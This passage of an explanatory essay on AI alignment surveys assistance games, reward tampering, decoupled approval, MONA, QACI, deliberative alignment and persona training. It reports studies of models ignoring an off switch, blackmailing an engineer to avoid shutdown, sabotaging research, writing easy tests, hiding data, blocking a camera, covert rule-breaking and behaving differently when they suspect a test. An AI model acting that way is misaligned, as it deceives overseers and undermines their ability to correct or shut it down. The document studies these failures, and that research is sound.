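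Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) quotes an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who has done most to promote assistance games. Russell answered that the AI goes wrong only if its prior assigns the true values zero probability. With a reasonable prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission for as long as it was unsure. He added that even if its final utility function were 0.1% off, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

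Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop asking once further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any learning rule people can now write down would by then have settled far from human values, and that maximising the result would be disastrous. He agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but said it has to be right the first time because the AI won't let anyone edit it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can no longer correct.

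Some defenders of assistance games accept that an assistant that had finished learning would ignore the off switch, and they see nothing wrong with that. They compare it to good parents, who don't obey a toddler who wishes them dead. They add that an AI with billions of years ahead of it could spend a thousand learning one more fact about what people want. But more time doesn't help if the AI's rule for interpreting the evidence is wrong, which is the case Yudkowsky's argument concerns. Uncertainty about the goal makes an AI safer while it still has a lot to learn, which may cover the systems of the near future, but developers still need a learning rule that leads the AI to the right goal.

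They also need a way to install it, and Yudkowsky's problem of the strawberry and the webcam is still unsolved. Russell thought future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program.

### Corrupting the signal and changing the people

*Wireheading* originally meant stimulating the brain's reward centre with an electrode. Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard wireheading problem for AI. In the easy problem, the AI corrupts its own reward signal. In the hard problem, it changes the people whose values it is supposed to serve so that they are easier to satisfy.

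*Observation-utility agents*, an idea Demski took from Dewey, deal with the easy problem. Such an agent contains its utility function and uses it to score the future it predicts for each plan. Suppose the care-home AI considers rewriting the function to give every day full marks. It uses its present function to score that plan, and the score is low because the residents would be neglected. A reinforcement learner that aimed to maximize its marks would score the same plan highly.

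This doesn't solve the hard problem. If the present function is "the residents get what they value", a plan to persuade them to want only television scores very well, because they would then get everything they value.

Demski considers having the AI help only the person as she is now, or was a moment ago. Nothing the AI does can change what she already wants, so it gains nothing by manipulating her. Suppose a care home resident has been a vegetarian for fifty years, but her dementia is advancing and by June she will be asking for bacon. In January the AI has no reason to talk her out of her convictions, as Demski intended. But if she hopes never to eat meat again, it has a reason to cancel the kitchen's bacon contract for the whole year. In June the same AI will try to get the contract back, because by then she wants bacon.

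Demski concedes this inconsistency, but says the AI is only as inconsistent as the person it helps. One reader objected that a much more capable agent can do more damage with the same inconsistency. In January the woman could have left a note for the cook, while the AI can make the change irreversible. Whether it should do so depends on how much say she thinks her later self ought to have, which she may never have considered. The proposal also does not protect her from changes she has no view about, such as slowly coming to prefer the AI's company to her daughter's.

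Demski also discusses fixing the AI's goal as the values people hold when they switch it on. That is more stable, but the AI might then manipulate their later selves or stop them from turning it off. Another idea, which he credits to Armstrong, is for the AI to plan as though it could not manipulate people. Demski's example is an AI that must not manipulate Sally, who is in a room with Ben. Both hear the same words and are equally persuadable, but the AI plans as though its words will convince Ben but not Sally, so its plans may make no sense.

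### Breaking the link between action and feedback

Other designs require the AI to understand less about people. They leave the feedback as it is but change how it reaches the AI, so that the AI gains nothing by interfering with the feedback.

Everitt and colleagues propose that an agent should evaluate plans with its *current reward function*, much as observation-utility agents do. They describe two versions, which differ in whether the agent takes later changes to the function into account. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that predicts its later choices will follow the corrected program has an incentive to avoid the correction by walking around the user. An agent that plans as if its present program will govern all its future choices has no incentive to avoid or seek the correction.

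In 2020 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *decoupled approval* for agents that learn directly from feedback. The agent's policy independently samples two actions. The agent takes one, and the supervisor rates the other. Suppose the care-home AI can either send a carer, which the inspector would score 3, or hack the rating software, which she would score 0. Hacking adds 5 to whatever score she enters. With ordinary feedback, hacking therefore receives 5, while sending a carer receives 3.

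Now suppose the AI hacks half the time and she scores a separately chosen action. Each action's average score rises by 2.5, so sending a carer gets 5.5 and hacking gets 2.5. In general, if *q* is the action she scores, *b* the action taken, *A*(*q*) her real opinion and *c*(*b*) the corruption, the average training update is

E[∇log π(*q*) × (*A*(*q*) + *c*(*b*))] = E[∇log π(*q*) × *A*(*q*)],

where π is the policy and ∇log π(*q*) is the change that makes *q* more likely. The corruption drops out because *b* is independent of *q* and the average of ∇log π(*q*) is zero. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where feedback passed through objects that the agent could move. Ordinary agents learned to tamper with them, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the task.

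*MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to stop an AI from learning tricks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of where it is likely to lead. An action that sets up a later trick therefore earns no extra reward when the trick succeeds, even if no one notices the trick.

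In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs would pass. In another, a model learned to hide a personal detail about loan applicants in its summaries so it could use the detail in later decisions. In a third, an agent in a grid blocked a camera so it could keep collecting reward. MONA prevented all three behaviors. However, an AI trained this way can't discover a good long-term plan by trial and error unless the overseer can see the merit of each step.

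The designs protect against different tricks in the care home.

| What the AI might try | Current reward function | Decoupled approval | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the software inflate every score | No gain | No gain | No gain from scores at later steps |
| Designing an easy inspection form to fill in later | Gains if the program rewards good forms | No gain unless the inspector approves of the form | No gain unless the overseer approves of the form |
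| Describing a plan so smoothly that raters miss its faults | Gains if the program has learned the raters' mistakes | Gains | Gains |

The last row shows the original problem of predictable errors. Decoupled approval assumes that corruption doesn't depend on which action the supervisor is scoring, but a misleading description affects only the action it describes.

### Goals that refer to hypothetical answers

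Alignment researcher Tamsin Leake's *question–answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) proposal uses a source of evidence that the AI cannot affect. Before anyone switches on the AI, a person receives a file containing a question, spends a set period alone with it and saves an answer. The AI's goal is a mathematical expression that locates the two files in a formal description of the universe, replaces the question with a different one, and refers to the answer the person would have given. One answer can set the next question, so the person could in effect think for a very long time. The final answer is a utility function, which the AI maximises.

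The interval is in the past, so the AI can't change the person to make her easier to satisfy. Nobody has to define "human" or "value" either, because the expression only has to pick out some data and what would have followed from it.

No computer could work out the answer exactly. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that this doesn't matter, because the AI can reason about what the expression refers to without computing it. A reader compares this to referring to "the contents of the box" without knowing what is inside. The essay accepts that if the expression refers to something other than the intended goal, a capable AI will notice the mistake and still maximise what the expression refers to. QACI therefore has the same weakness as an assistance game with a bad learning rule.

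Readers raised other difficulties. The person's answers might reflect her own confusions, or she might develop worse values once she realised how much power her answers had. One reader would not trust even his own values under those conditions, and wanted the goal to refer to a social process that most people could justifiably trust. The AI also has to act sensibly before it has worked out what the expression implies. QACI specifies only which goal would be safe, so developers would still need a way to make a trained network pursue a mathematical expression.

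## Describing the target in words

Leake's proposal uses mathematics because nobody can define a word like "value" precisely enough for a computer program. That reason looks weaker now that computers work with ordinary language. A manager can tell a language model to keep the residents well rather than just make the report look good, and the model can explain the difference and will usually try to act on it. Some researchers think this makes the whole problem easier than expected. Others reply that the part language models have solved was never the hard part.

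### Finding a concept and caring about it

In the discussion beneath *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he expected a very capable AI to understand what he meant by English words, and even what a more intelligent version of him would want the words to refer to. One could then find the variable in the AI's world model that matches a human concept by expressing the concept in English. Making the AI care about that variable would be a separate task, which Ngo called the motivation problem.

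Wentworth answered with the example of an AI that has learned in training to maximise how often he pushes a button. He promises to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pushed the button. So even if the right concept exists inside the AI, developers still need a way to refer to it when they construct the training signal.

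Another reader doubted that a description in English would even identify the right concept. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might include only what matters for efficient fusion and leave out safety, which is part of a person's concept. Physicists have likewise used the word "gravity" in several theories that explain it differently.

One commenter distinguished two possible meanings of "the AI understands what I mean." The AI might know which things in the world the daughter's word "comfortable" refers to. Or it might be very good at predicting what she will say and do when somebody uses the word, and at using the word to influence her. When the report hides her mother's pain, an AI with only the second skill knows that the daughter will call her mother comfortable. Conversation gives plenty of evidence of that skill, but the commenter thought it was an open question whether having enough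 of it would ever amount to sharing her meaning.

Ngo also objected that Wentworth's definition made a pointer depend on the AI's motives. He imagined four aliens who all understand human happiness. The first obeys any command it understands, so an English phrase is enough. The second learns from rewards and needs labelled examples. The third needs brain surgery, so somebody has to identify the right neurons. The fourth would acquire human values only after thousands of years of selective breeding. Ngo thought that if a pointer is whatever gets each alien to act well, the word covers a whole plan for alignment.

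Wentworth replied that every case has the same difficulty. The command has to include everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples must reward only the intended target, and the neurons must keep their meaning in new situations. He limited the pointers problem to specifying the target well enough for an AI to follow, and excluded the job of making the AI follow that specification.

Today's language models most resemble the alien that obeys commands. But developers trained them to obey partly by rewarding them, as with the alien that learns from examples. An English instruction therefore works as a pointer only to the extent that earlier training taught the model to do what instructions mean, rather than what graders of its answers would accept.

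### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 was evidence against some older warnings. He directed this claim at Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on AI alignment since the 2000s. He agreed that they had never expected a capable AI to fail to understand human values. His claim was instead about what MIRI called *value identification*, the task of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is.

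An AI that understands human values might still lie or say nothing, so its understanding alone doesn't give developers a function that judges whether outcomes are good. GPT-4, however, answers when people ask it to judge an outcome, and Barnett thought its answers were close to an average person's. Developers could soon ask a later version that also handles images and other inputs, and use its answers as the function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it judged.

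Barnett supported his reading of MIRI's position with a 2017 talk by Soares. In the talk, Soares discussed a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey had left things he cared about out of the broom's objective. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

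Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, rather than its predictions. A reader restated the dispute in terms of information. A complex target takes many bits to specify, so an AI is unlikely to end up caring about it by chance, but "ask GPT what's good" takes very few. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side.

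A critic pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks it makes alignment much easier. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model that was part of the AI could share its knowledge and give better-informed advice. But a planner that chose whichever plan the adviser praised would still have a reason to look for plans the adviser misjudged.

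Soares made this his main objection. He had predicted, a year or more before GPT-4 appeared, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. But he doubted that the concept behind their answers would survive strong optimisation. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a language model judges plans for the care home correctly except for one plan in 10,000, which is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. The model would get an almost perfect mark on an ordinary exam. If a planner takes the best-scoring of ten random plans, the chance that it picks a harmful one is about 0.1%. With 10,000 plans the chance is about 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%.

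Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand that an AI have better moral judgement than a person. Soares answered that he wasn't asking for a superhuman ethicist. He said that a person who could think for a long time might steer the future well, yet a concept extracted from her brain could still be a terrible thing to maximise. He thought that few people have an explicit concept of what the distant future should be like, and that people's values lie partly in how they would reflect and settle conflicts among their wishes. Another reader suggested that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

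Barnett seems right that ordinary moral judgement is now easier to put into usable form than MIRI's writings had suggested. This helps with an AI that fills a rota and calls doctors, but it helps less as the AI searches through more plans.

### The genie that understands

Bensinger argued in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, that understanding a wish does not make an AI grant it as intended. He was answering people who held that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. He replied that programmers have to write the first version's goal while the AI is too simple to understand an instruction like "be friendly". The AI may later understand perfectly what they wanted, but by then it has the goal they actually wrote and no reason to replace it. Barnett notes that such a genie is obedient, in that it pursues exactly the objective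 it received, but it doesn't care about the intention behind it.

Language models reverse that order, because pretraining gives a network a good grasp of "be friendly" before reinforcement learning gives it anything like a goal. MIRI's researchers had not foreseen this. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early.

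The other half of Bensinger's argument still holds, because something must connect the AI's understanding to what it does. Yudkowsky saw little hope in using a model's picture of how humans talk about morality to direct a superintelligence. He would prefer an AI to value things like having a low impact or accepting correction, but he thought the training text wouldn't contain these values because people don't have them. A reader replied that people do write about them, so a language model could still have the concepts.

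### Where the grader comes back

Developers now write down at length what they want their models to be like. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave and whose instructions they should prioritise when instructions conflict.

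Such documents depend on a reader who can fill the gaps. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text is such a large part of its training. If so, ontology mismatch is a smaller worry for models trained this way than for an AI that learned about the care home from sensors alone.

A document can't change a network until someone uses it in training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes a constitution as an input to training rather than a statement of how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about a written policy before answering.

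1. Developers write the policy.
2. A model answers requests with the relevant part of the policy in front of it, and reasons about how the policy applies.
3. A grader, which is another language model, compares each answer with the policy, and the developers keep the answers that score well.
4. The developers train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards further answers that a grader with access to the policy judges to comply.

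The target is described in words until the third step. From then on, the result depends on whether the grader thinks the answer fits those words. If the care-home AI leaves a lapse out of its report, a grader that sees only the policy and the report will judge that the AI has complied.

In the fifth step, OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from the grader so that reward doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that merely pleases the grader. This keeps the reasoning more useful as evidence, but the grader still judges the answer. Anthropic's method also includes grading. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, both of which can help train later versions.

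A grader with a written policy still has advantages over an inspector with a rating form. Developers can check a disputed score against the text, and the text can mention faults that inspectors tend to forget. However, one model that grades millions of answers will probably repeat the same mistakes, and predictable mistakes favour a feedback model.

### Fewer covert actions, more suspicion of tests

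In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a demanding test of deliberative alignment. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short policy that forbade strategic deception and covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then measured how often the models took covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed considerably from the training.

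| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it beforehand, although further probing still found misconduct. Such large effects in unfamiliar situations are hard to explain if the models had only memorised approved answers.

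But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in an alignment test. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it didn't. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models getting better at noticing tests, which Apollo Research and OpenAI said they couldn't rule out.

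A model would produce the low rates in the table whether it had learned to avoid covert action or to follow the policy whenever a grader might be applying it. More evaluations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these two cases. Removing the model's written suspicions that it is being tested wouldn't either, since models can detect a test without mentioning it.

### Teaching reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training examples of good behaviour were much less effective than examples that also explained it. They worked on a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Their main measure averages results across three such temptations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4 after training on different material.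 A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training material | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an AI refuses similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, with more discussion of the AI's ethics and values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which an AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
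| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice is the most interesting case because it never shows an AI resisting temptation. The user has the dilemma, and the AI only discusses it. A habit of refusing particular offers couldn't easily carry over from this advice to the tests, but a general way of weighing reasons could. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, since the rewritten answers may have been better in several other ways.

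Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing the refusals with the preference model that Anthropic used in training, but this worked even less well than choosing them with a language-model judge. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

They also trained models to predict documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Combined with ordinary conversation training, a large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. This step uses a description without a grader, since nobody scores the model's compliance while it learns to predict a document. Graders still influenced the result indirectly, because the researchers chose among collections by how models performed in tests.

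Good test scores could also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that imitated the temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Models that had learned the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully applied the description to themselves. This gap remained in Opus 4.5.

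All this comes from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its rewards encourage cheating, and they say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. In some experiments, learning to cheat has led to misconduct in other situations.

### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a description would change what a model does. It suggests that pretraining makes a network something like an author, able to write many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one can ask what sort of character would have given that answer. For example, a character who sneaks flaws into code without being asked is probably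 malicious in other ways too.

On this account, facts about a character should influence the model, as should examples of the character's conduct. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this account. Researchers trained a network on many statements saying that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the network to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no example had shown it doing so.

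On this account, words are more likely to pick out a goal than Wentworth's argument suggests. A devoted nurse in a story both knows what comfort is and wants to provide it, even on nights when nobody checks. A network that selected this character would take on the knowledge and the wish together. Anthropic's constitution can then describe a new kind of character with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with people switching it off.

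Pretraining text also includes the nurse who mainly wants to keep the inspector happy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network starts out giving the devoted nurse four times the probability of this inspector-pleaser. Most training examples don't change the odds because both nurses would give the same answer. But in three examples, the grader misses a hidden fault and rewards an answer that the pleaser would give 90% of the time and the devoted nurse 10%. Each of these multiplies the pleaser's odds by nine, so after all three the pleaser is about 182 times as probable as the devoted nurse. If documents had first raised the devoted nurse's odds to 1,000 to 1, the devoted nurse would still be slightly more probable after three such examples, but much less probable after a fourth.

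Real training is more complicated than this, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence is against treating it as only updating on which character is speaking.

A larger uncertainty is whether anything besides the character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network only simulates, and any goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves them. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* makes the related point that the effect of each of three popular alignment techniques depends on how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

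The evidence from one of Marks and colleagues' experiments is mixed. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes, and they stopped the message just before the result. In one version, the model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The original pretrained network typically gave the two results about equal chances. Because the result was part of the user's message, the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could give networks goals that don't belong to any character. However, they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially.
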